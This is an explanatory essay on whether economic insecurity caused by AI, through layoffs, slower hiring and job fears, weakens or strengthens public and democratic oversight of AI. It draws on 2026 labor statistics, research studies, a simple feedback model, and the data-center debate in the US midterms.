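# Could AI-driven economic insecurity weaken public oversight of AI?

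## What public oversight of AI requires, and how insecure AI has made people so far

Public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that citizens examine and constrain how companies and governments build and use AI, either directly or through elected bodies, courts, unions, the press and campaign groups. Economic insecurity is the risk or fear of losing income without an adequate cushion, whether or not the loss has happened. Researchers disagree about how economic insecurity affects public oversight. Some argue that people who lose work to AI, or expect to, will have less attention, trust and energy for scrutinizing it when scrutiny matters most. Others expect threatened workers to demand strict rules. A third group thinks bargaining power matters more than people's state of mind, because employers and governments that no longer need people's labor have less reason to listen to them.

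These positions all rest on assumptions about how oversight works in practice, how many people it needs to pay attention, and how much insecurity AI has caused so far.

### The channels of scrutiny

Elections involve the most people, but voters choose between candidates who differ on dozens of issues, so it is seldom clear from the result what they want done about AI. Between elections, legislatures write laws, hold hearings and can compel witnesses to testify. Government agencies also consult the public. In the United States, a federal agency must generally publish a draft of a proposed regulation, accept written comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. People who believe an AI system has harmed them can complain to a regulator or sue. A lawsuit can win them compensation, and the court may also order a company to hand over internal documents that journalists and legislators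 could not otherwise get.

Unions watch AI from inside the workplace. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) describes several current efforts. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, wants employers to disclose how they use AI, to guarantee that it will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts, and to stop automating decisions on hiring, firing and discipline. National Nurses United, which represents more than 225,000 nurses, insists on union approval for any technology that affects patient care. Members of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, won an arbitration case that forced the owner of the news website Politico to shut down two AI tools in May 2026. The tools had produced reports full of errors, without editorial review. As the Politico case illustrates, union oversight needs people close enough to a system to see its mistakes and a contract that obliges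 the employer to answer them, and workers get both through their jobs.

Local planning decisions give residents a say over data centers, the large buildings of computers that run AI. A developer usually needs permission from a town or county, which brings a public hearing. Garekar found signs against data centers in towns near Philadelphia and reports that the environmental activist Erin Brockovich has gathered nearly 4,000 complaints about such sites across the country. Most of the grievances concern noise, water, electricity and utility bills. A planning board can refuse or delay a data center but has little power to examine what the AI models there do.

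### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists commonly sort these channels using a distinction from McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, which describes two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves. They examine a sample of an agency's activities by reading documents and holding hearings, and hope that the chance of inspection keeps the agency honest elsewhere. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups see what an agency is doing, object to it and seek a remedy, and legislators step in when somebody objects. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators had good reason to prefer alarms, because other people do the work of looking and the problems that reach Congress are ones constituents care about. The shortage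 of patrols was therefore not a sign, as critics had thought, that Congress was neglecting its duty.

Later scholars have qualified this account. Congress does a lot of oversight that no particular alarm prompted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that legislators mostly wait for complaints. Federal agencies also have inspectors general, internal auditors whose work is closer to a patrol.

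The original argument concerned Congress and the bureaucracy, but it extends fairly easily to AI. A regulator that tests models before release, or audits the software a company uses to screen job applicants, is running a patrol. A nurse who reports a dangerous recommendation from a hospital's AI system, or an employee who leaks a safety report to a newspaper, is ringing an alarm.

Patrols need fewer attentive people than alarms do. A small staff of paid inspectors with technical skill and legal access can run a patrol. Ordinary citizens are needed mainly to elect the legislators who create and fund the inspectorate, and to defend its budget if someone tries to cut it. Alarms need somebody alert in every place where harm might occur. That person has to notice the harm, suspect that AI had a part in it, know where to complain and have the time to persist. An applicant rejected by a screening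 program may receive only a form letter and never learn that a program was involved.

Not everyone has to be alert, though. If *n* people witness a harm and each independently reports it with probability *p*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 witnesses and a 10% chance each, that is about 88%. If insecurity halves each person's chance to 5%, it falls to 64%. With only three witnesses, the same halving lowers it from 27% to 14%. A general loss of attention therefore does the most damage, proportionally, where few people can see the problem. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because layoffs at a single workplace may distract or remove all the witnesses at once.

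An alarm must also reach someone with a reason to respond. Legislators respond to complaints partly because voters might reward or punish them, so a single report can reveal a problem but may not be enough to get it fixed. Journalists and campaign groups help by collecting scattered complaints, checking them and presenting them in a way that politicians find hard to ignore. A few full-time watchers can therefore do the work of many part-time ones.

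Those organizations have money troubles of their own. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). News organizations announced 2,450 layoffs from January to November 2026, 9% more than in the same months of 2025. Nonprofits announced 22,487, 22% fewer than a year earlier but nearly four times their total for all of 2024. The firm attributes the nonprofit cuts to tighter grants, government funding and donations, not to AI, and most of the people affected presumably had nothing to do with technology policy. Still, the figures suggest that if citizens stop watching AI, they cannot count on professionals to do it for them.

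### Poverty, job loss, hardship and fear

Writers on this subject often conflate four conditions that can occur separately. Poverty means living on a low income, which statisticians usually measure over a year against a set threshold. Job loss is an event, and a software engineer with savings and a working spouse can go through it without becoming poor or missing a bill. Acute financial hardship is a period, often of days, when a person cannot cover ordinary expenses, and someone in steady work can experience it in the week before payday. Fear of job loss is an expectation that can trouble a well-paid person for years, even if the job turns out to be safe.

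Evidence about one of these conditions does not necessarily apply to the others. An experiment with people waiting for a paycheck tests the effects of acute hardship, and it may be weak evidence about an accountant who sleeps badly because of a news story about automation. Young people who cannot get hired because of AI do not fit neatly into any of the four conditions, since they have not lost a job and many have parents who keep them out of poverty.

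The same distinctions apply to the most commonly proposed remedy, a guaranteed minimum income, or income floor. A government can provide one by topping up incomes below a certain level and withdrawing the payment as people earn more, or by paying everyone a universal basic income without conditions. Either way, the payment limits how far a person's income can fall. A floor of $1,000 a month would cover many of the bills that cause acute hardship. But a worker on $6,000 a month who lost her job would still lose more than four-fifths of her income, so that floor might do little to ease her fear of losing her job.

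### Jobs and layoffs in late 2026

The most detailed evidence on AI and work comes from the United States, where unemployment has fallen over the past year. It was 4.4% in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly release, *The Employment Situation* (2026). The Bureau put it at 4.1% in October 2026, and it fell to 4.0% in November.

Unemployment fell to 4% in November even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. Analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. The rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labor force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The official rate generally counts only people who have looked for work in the previous four weeks, so people who give up the search are no longer counted as unemployed. Over the year, the labor force shrank by a million.

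Economists read this in very different ways. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that the economy has run short of idle workers. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) includes a more measured comment from the economist Dean Baker. He said that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. If he is right, hiring can stay weak for a long time without raising the headline unemployment rate. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's influence may appear in slower hiring rather than rising unemployment.

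Workers also have reason to feel insecure about their pay. Hourly wages grew by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, according to Rainey, so even the average worker who kept a job could buy less with an hour's pay.

Layoffs that employers blame on AI have risen steeply. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 announced cuts from January to November 2026, against 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same period, to 692,510, so AI's share rose from roughly 5% to 21%. In November that share reached 28%, and consumer goods makers and insurers joined technology companies in citing AI.

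These numbers are based on the reasons employers give, which may not be the real ones. A company that is shrinking because of poor sales has a motive to tell investors that it is modernizing. Some announced cuts never take place, and others are years away. Procter & Gamble, one of the companies that cited AI in November, plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The monthly count is also volatile, rising from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November, which looks more like the result of a few large announcements than a steady trend. The count also leaves out jobs that companies quietly decide not to fill.

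### How much of the change is due to AI

The best-known study of the question, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), focuses on unfilled jobs. It uses payroll records from ADP, a company that processes wages for other firms. Its main sample follows a fixed set of firms, which together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. The study ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly help with or take over, divides them into five groups, and tracks employment in each group by age.

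They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and it grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. The decline among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, and it occurred in occupations where people use AI more to replace tasks than to assist with them.

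Economists disagree about how much of that 19% AI has caused. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen set out both sides in a plain-language companion piece, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026). The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they account for the education that different occupations require, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data.

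The point about education could mean that something other than AI has hurt jobs for graduates. AI could also be hurting those jobs itself, since language models are good at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that formal education teaches. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have settled this, and they describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

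Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in the government's household survey. They compared June, July and August 2026, the months when each new class enters the job market, with the previous four summers. Unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

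The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues count jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count graduates without work. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but now works in a store is missing from the first count without being added to the second. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest change among 22- to 25-year-olds. Still, Fairlie and Wu's results make it hard to believe that AI had shut large numbers of new graduates out of work altogether by the summer of 2026.

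Studies disagree more sharply about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find an effect on employment and little on base pay, while *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reports the reverse. Edlich and Slok, economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models. Occupations with heavy AI use had a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable change in employment. The decline was largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of earners. Pooling workers of all ages may explain part of the disagreement, because it would dilute a hiring slump that affects only the youngest, but it does not explain the difference over wages. The disagreement matters for public oversight because the first account implies that AI mostly hurts educated people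 in their early twenties, while the second implies that it holds down the pay of people who already earn the least.

Forecasts differ even more. The labor economist Guy Berger is fairly confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, but he expects unpleasant disruption, with falling wages and costly moves for the workers it hits (*Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic has published three scenarios for the economy, and in the most extreme, nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030, according to In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the industry. The data so far show no job losses on that scale.

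### Fear and measured losses

Few American workers say they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 of them that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 95% said they had not. 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement.

Even 3% is much more than employers acknowledge. In a workforce of roughly 170 million, it would mean about five million people, whereas Challenger, Gray & Christmas has linked only 214,218 announced job cuts to AI since 2023. Both numbers are unreliable, because the firm misses layoffs that employers don't announce or don't attribute to AI, and the survey estimate rests on fewer than 40 respondents, who may not know why their employer let them go.

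Far more people are pessimistic about AI than report losses from it. In a February 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which Garekar cites, only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 19% expected it to improve the economy. Nearly two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But these questions were about the country, and a person can be pessimistic about the national economy while feeling safe at work, so the answers are at best an indirect guide to how many people fear for their own jobs.

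There are still good reasons to think that fear of losing a job to AI spreads faster than the job losses themselves. News reports tend to make the numbers sound more definite than they are. Garekar wrote in June that more than 115,000 jobs "have already been lost to AI in 2026", a figure that probably derives from counts of announced cuts. Long notice periods also spread fear to people who will keep their jobs. When Procter & Gamble says that it will shed up to 30% of its product-supply workers by 2030, at least 70% stand to keep their jobs, but for several years hardly any of them can be sure of it. A hiring slowdown also worries people who are in work, because they would find it harder to get another job if they lost theirs. Research on how people behave when they expect to lose a job therefore probably applies to many more Americans at present than research on people who have lost one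 to AI.

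## The argument that insecurity weakens public scrutiny of AI

*Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (Lahlou, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which economic insecurity makes a society less able to govern AI, and ungoverned AI deepens inequality. Lahlou places this loop within a broader problem, societal cognitive overload, in which citizens, institutions and governments face more information and complexity than they can process and so make worse decisions.

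In Lahlou's account, workers whose jobs are at risk have to decide what to retrain for and find work in a job market that AI has made harder to understand. The effort and worry tire them, which leaves them less able to take part in an informed public discussion of AI. Policymakers are also overloaded, by the pace of the technology and by lobbying, and the burden of oversight often pushes them towards deregulation. Companies can then deploy AI with few constraints, which makes more people insecure. Lahlou cites earlier research on how automation affects jobs and how job loss affects health, but he infers the link to weaker governance himself and offers no data on it.

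In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) criticize AI safety research for concentrating on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophes such as AI-assisted bioterrorism while neglecting AI's effects on people's livelihoods. They argue that replacing human labor could weaken the control people exercise as voters and consumers, as well as the influence they have because society needs their participation. They regard this as an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller losses build up until they destabilize a society, rather than a single decisive event such as an AI takeover. They also worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over its regulators. Their remedies include stronger unemployment insurance, retraining, and a role for workers in lobbying on AI policy. This is a position paper and does not test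 whether insecure workers scrutinize AI less.

Some writers think job loss and inequality could threaten democracy itself. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) reviewed explanations for the rise and survival of modern democracies and concluded that large-scale automation of labor and rising inequality threaten democracy more than any other change AI might bring. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize for work on political institutions and prosperity, told Angelo (2026), in *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’ warns…*, that "U.S. democracy is not going to survive" if the country keeps destroying jobs and creating inequality.

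These writers' claims combine into a cycle, though none of them sets out every step. AI takes people's jobs or makes them fear for their income. They become preoccupied with money, and some withdraw from politics or turn to leaders who reject constraints. Companies and governments then deploy AI with less scrutiny, more people lose work, and the process repeats.

### From AI to insecurity

The chain can begin without mass unemployment. Santens (2026), in *There will be a growing sense that life is becoming more luck-driven*, points out that the threat of replacement can hold down wages and worsen conditions for people who keep their jobs. Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, thinks a society becomes brittle when people feel that one bad month could ruin them. Fear may also have political effects before any jobs disappear, according to research described in ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About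 Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy Before Job Loss*. Few American workers say that they have lost a job to AI, so if the chain is already operating in the United States, it must be operating mostly through fear.

Optimists reply that labor markets recover. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Angelo that people have always found better jobs after technological change. Hazra and colleagues concede that their concern about permanent displacement may be overstated, citing the new industries that followed the Industrial Revolution.

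Even if insecurity is temporary, it can do lasting damage to oversight if it comes at the wrong time. A programmer who will have a better job in five years may still spend those years worrying about the mortgage, and governments may write the first serious rules for AI during that time. The argument would be weaker if the recovery were quick or if most people never felt their jobs were threatened.

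### Three routes to weaker scrutiny

Insecurity could weaken scrutiny by narrowing people's attention, by driving them out of politics, or by making authoritarian leaders more attractive. The argument holds if any one of these effects is substantial. Even if money worries didn't affect attention, insecure people might still stop voting, or vote for a leader who dismantles the institutions that hold AI companies to account.

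The attention route is the closest to Lahlou's own account. It relies on scarcity theory, the claim that having too little of something changes how anyone thinks. Psychologists have tested this claim in experiments on financial stress. The effect would weaken public oversight only if it lasted long enough to matter politically and reduced attention that people would otherwise have given to AI. Someone who never followed AI policy has no such attention to lose, and an accountant who fears automation may even read more about AI than before because it could affect her income.

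AI may also make scrutiny easier. A tired worker can now ask a chatbot to draft a complaint to a regulator in a few minutes. But if millions of people do this, regulators may not be able to keep up. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes governance as a loop in which institutions take in public demands, process them, and report back in a form that people can understand and challenge. The paper warns that AI-written submissions could overwhelm the processing stage even when every submission is legitimate. Fluent writing would also stop being a useful sign of how much a citizen knows or cares. So oversight could get worse while insecurity rises, without insecurity being the cause.

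People can withdraw while still paying attention. A person can understand exactly what an employer's AI system is doing and still decide that a union meeting is not worth the bus fare, or that no politician will help. Studies of voter turnout among people in financial difficulty are relevant to this kind of withdrawal. But withdrawal weakens oversight of AI only if the people who leave would have pressed for scrutiny and those who remain do not make up for their absence.

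There is some evidence that people who expect harm from AI are also more disillusioned with politics. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Among workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, pessimism about politics and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose more steeply in those who valued their work for purpose, community or status than in those who worked mainly for the money. This gives some reason to doubt that replacing lost income would be enough to keep people politically engaged. But the survey can't show whether fear of AI caused the pessimism or whether pessimistic people also expect the worst of AI. Believing that the system is rigged can also make people angry enough to take part in politics rather than give up on it.

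Insecurity could also weaken scrutiny by drawing people who stay politically active toward authoritarian politics. Jacobs reviews research linking exposure to automation with authoritarian nostalgia, hostility to outsiders and votes for right-wing populists, and suggests that lost status and purpose may help explain why welfare payments have not prevented these reactions. Voters who move in this direction may care mainly about immigration or national decline and get a party's AI policy along with the rest of its program, even if they don't want less regulation of AI.

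In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined how radical-right parties talk about AI. They analyzed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, using a language model to classify the 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. Earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support radical-right parties. Yet these parties talk about AI much as the mainstream right does. When members of either group took a clear view of AI in a speech, they presented it as an opportunity roughly 80% to 86% of the time. The radical right generally favors investment and adoption over restriction.

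An insecure worker who votes for the radical right may therefore be helping a party that wants faster deployment. Votes for the radical left could have the opposite effect. In the same study, about nine in ten such speeches by radical-left members described AI as a threat to work, and regulation was those parties' main response. The effect on oversight depends largely on which parties insecure voters choose, and also on what leaders do to courts, the press and unions. An authoritarian government could weaken public oversight even while imposing strict controls on AI for its own purposes, if it prevented citizens from examining how the state uses AI.

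### From weaker scrutiny to more displacement

Companies usually stay attentive when the public becomes less so, which could lead to the regulatory capture that Hazra and colleagues worry about. A legislator who hears weekly from industry lobbyists and seldom from constituents has little reason to resist the lobbyists. Job losses can also remove the people who provide public scrutiny. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay on AI and authoritarianism, observes that many of the occupations most at risk, including journalism, involve investigating and criticizing powerful institutions. Oversight that relies on paid inspectors should be less affected.

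Weaker scrutiny less obviously leads to more job losses. It would do so only if oversight had been holding displacement back, and legislators wrote most existing rules to govern particular AI systems, not to manage an economic transition. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), a proposal for measuring AI's effects on welfare, finds that no AI governance framework sets a numerical limit on job displacement or requires governments to monitor its effects on wages and labor-force participation. A government could stop enforcing many existing rules without causing more layoffs. Union contracts are a more plausible restraint, as the Politico arbitration suggests, and so are future laws.

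Parliaments have shown limited interest in passing such laws. Chueri and Törnberg found that speeches on AI and work made up less than 1% of the total even in early 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% involved enabling or investing in AI and 21.8% involved regulating or restricting it. The study does not show that economic insecurity weakened scrutiny, though believers in the loop could take these figures as a sign that scrutiny is already weak. The figures could equally mean that there is little restraint for insecurity to weaken.

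There is at least a theoretical reason to think companies would automate too much if governments left them alone. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which laid-off workers spend less on what the industry sells. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does, laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Automating the task saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. If the industry has ten equal firms, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

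Each firm therefore automates more than is best for the firms as a group. If adapting each further task to AI becomes steadily more expensive, so that firms stop short of full automation, they automate nearly twice as many tasks as would maximize their combined profits. They do so even if they all foresee the result, because a firm that held back would lose the savings and still suffer from its rivals' layoffs. In the model, a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes rivals eliminates the excess automation, while a universal basic income does not change the incentive to automate.

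A legislature would have to pass such a tax over the objections of the companies that would pay it, and an attentive public would presumably make that more likely. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model doesn't include voters. It gives a reason why weak oversight could hurt workers, but it doesn't show that insecurity weakens oversight.

If this last step fails, there is no loop, but insecurity could still reduce public oversight. In that case, AI would do more harm of other kinds, such as unfair hiring decisions or unsafe medical advice, without necessarily taking more jobs.

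### A simple model of the loop

A small calculation, offered purely as an illustration, shows how much depends on the strength of each step. Let displacement be the percentage of workers who have lost work to AI, and let oversight start at 100 points. Each percentage point of displacement lowers oversight by *a* points, and each lost point of oversight raises displacement by *b* percentage points. An initial shock then returns as further displacement of *ab* times its size, then (*ab*)² times, and so on. As long as *ab* is between 0 and 1, the total is

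initial shock × (1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + …) = initial shock × 1/(1 − *ab*).

Suppose AI initially displaces 5% of workers, and that *a* and *b* are both 0.3. Oversight falls by 1.5 points, which displaces another 0.45% of workers, which lowers oversight by a further 0.135 points. The additions shrink quickly, and total displacement settles at about 5.5%. Higher values of *a* and *b* can make the total much larger.

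| *a* | *b* | *ab* | Multiplier | Total displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.10 | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 9.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.26 | 26.3% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | None | Rises by 5 points every round |

When *ab* equals 1, each round is as large as the one before, and when it is above 1, each round is larger. In either case the formula no longer applies, and displacement keeps growing until something outside the model stops it, at the latest when there are no more jobs to lose.

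The three routes all contribute to *a*. Suppose each contributed 0.1 and one of them did not exist. Then *a* would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, and with *b* still at 0.3, the multiplier would fall from 1.10 to 1.06. Adding the routes together probably overstates their combined effect, since a person who has stopped voting cannot also vote for an authoritarian. If *b* is zero, the multiplier is 1 however large *a* is.

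Nobody has measured either factor, and there is no accepted unit for oversight. The factors may not be constant either. A society might lose 2% of its jobs with little effect on its politics but break down politically at 20%, in which case the present mild disruption would be poor evidence about a severe one. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an extreme case in which AI triggers political and economic feedbacks with "explosively bad outcomes", which he presents as a tail risk, not a forecast. In Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek warn of a similar spiral in which inequality and the erosion of democracy worsen each other.

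Even the sign of *a* is uncertain. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest in *Automation and Its Discontents* that automation could turn people against AI and create enough political pressure for a ban on risky development. If displacement strengthened oversight, *a* would be negative and the loop would dampen the shock. With *a* at −0.3 and *b* at 0.3, an initial displacement of 5% would shrink to about 4.6%.

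## The argument that job fears create demand for AI rules

The loop would work in the opposite direction if people who felt threatened by AI watched it more closely. A bookkeeper who had no opinion about AI in 2023 has good reason to form one when her employer starts testing software that does her job. If enough voters are in her position, politicians can gain by promising to do something about it.

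In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He admits that this will sound absurd to most Americans, since AI played no part in the 2024 race. He cites two studies which found that the capabilities of leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, the models of late 2028 would be about 250 times as capable as those of early 2026. McGuire is sure that some people will lose their jobs, but not how many, or whether they will find other work. Even brief job losses would cause real hardship, and he expects a backlash from voters who will not be consoled by productivity statistics. He thinks the near-absence of federal regulation cannot last under that pressure, but that a drastic pause in AI development would be just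 as hard to sustain.

The figure of 250 is weak evidence about jobs. Studies of this kind usually measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the number of workers it replaces does not grow in proportion to that length. McGuire also expects voters to object to AI that helps people hack computers or engineer viruses, and to a government that uses AI to monitor its citizens. AI could dominate the 2028 election for those reasons even if unemployment stayed low.

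### How a grievance becomes pressure for rules

McGuire's argument relies on the mobilization model, the theory that hardship drives people into politics, especially when parties or movements organize them. Hardship gives people a grievance, but to affect policy they must also blame something that a government or an employer could change, believe that acting might help, and find a way to act. Someone who loses her job to AI may blame herself or a weak economy instead of AI.

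Organization matters because one person can achieve very little alone. If a rule on automation would save a worker $20,000, and a letter to her representative raises the chance of its passing by one in a million, the letter is worth two cents to her, less than the price of a stamp. But if a union persuades 200,000 such workers to give $5 each and spends the million dollars on a campaign that raises the chance by one percentage point, the campaign is worth $200 to each of them. Any one worker would still do better to keep her $5 and let the others pay, so organizers also need something to hold the group together, such as regular dues, loyalty or anger at a common opponent.

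Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. But these workers are hard to organize, and graduates who can't find a job have no coworkers to organize with. Garekar points out that AI job losses are diffuse, whereas factory closures devastated particular places, and that unions represent only part of the white-collar workforce now at risk.

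A data center is a much easier target for opposition than AI's effects on jobs. It has an address and usually a date for a public hearing, and the people it bothers are neighbors. The mobilization model would therefore predict louder opposition to data centers than to job effects, which is roughly what happened in the United States in 2026.

### Local opposition to data centers

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center near them in March 2026, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. When Gallup asked for reasons in April, half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Others mentioned pollution, traffic, better uses for the land or higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI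 itself.

Jobs came up mainly among people who wanted a data center, 55% of whom said it would bring work. In this debate, "jobs" usually means construction and maintenance at the site, not the office work that AI might replace. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists job creation among the public's concerns, along with electricity rates and water use. The complaint is presumably that data centers employ few people for their size.

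Electricity prices, the most obvious explanation for the opposition, seem to account for only part of it. Harvard's Salata Institute describes an analysis by the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere in which people who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. The estimate fell by about half when he took account of their beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and the quality of local life. In a Caltech experiment, randomly selected participants read that a data center uses about as much electricity each month as 100,000 homes. More than 60% of participants opposed a local data center, whether or not they had read this comparison.

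Opposition to data centers could still be an outlet for worries about work. A person with no say in whether her employer automates her job can vote against a data center. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns. He found that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that AI executives' warnings about job losses had added to the anxiety.

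However, if fear for jobs had caused the recent growth in opposition, people should also have become more pessimistic about AI or more eager to regulate it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition to a local data center rose by 12 points after March, while Americans' expectations of AI and their views on regulating it hardly changed. Gallup also found no meaningful difference in opposition between income groups or education levels. That is weaker evidence, because a well-paid programmer may fear for her job more than a badly paid cleaner does.

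### The November midterms

By the summer, both parties were running ads against data centers. In August, Levy (2026) wrote in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that opposition to them had transformed the midterms and brought President Trump to the industry's defense.

Estimates of the spending vary widely. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on ads against data centers. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, cites estimates of $60 million for ads about AI and tech accountability in more than 130 federal and governors' races. The figures are hard to reconcile, because the second category should include ads against data centers. Even the lower figure is a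 large change from 2020 to 2024, when Tech Oversight counted only two Democratic ads that mentioned Big Tech.

The most common theme in these ads, according to Tech Oversight, linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Candidates also warned of AI's dangers, promised to protect children and criticized the use of AI to deny people health coverage. Job losses do not appear in the group's summary of themes. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption", and that voters saw builders collecting tax breaks while their own electricity bills went up. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires, and won Husted's seat.

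Democrats took control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also ended long Republican holds on the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026). The clearest results were in local ballot contests on data centers, where opponents of development won 40 of 41. Voters in these contests, which took place in ten states, were concerned about electricity costs and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Such contests tend to take place where opponents have already organized, so the results probably exaggerate how one-sided opinion is elsewhere.

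It is harder to tell whether AI changed the results for Congress. Newsweek had rated every member on AI policy, and it classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election as "AI boosters". That means little without a comparison with the Republicans who won, many of whom may have been boosters too. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that most voters had had enough of Trump. It draws on the AP Voter Poll, a survey of midterm voters in all 50 states.

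Newsweek's ratings also suggest why job fears had so little influence on the campaign. On average, Democrats and Republicans in Congress held similar positions on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, and on safety, regulation and national security. They clearly differed only on data centers. A worker who feared automation therefore had no obvious party to vote for, whereas the mobilization model depends on someone trying to recruit her.

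The AI industry's own spending also had little to do with jobs. Super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, put $79 million of AI money into races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

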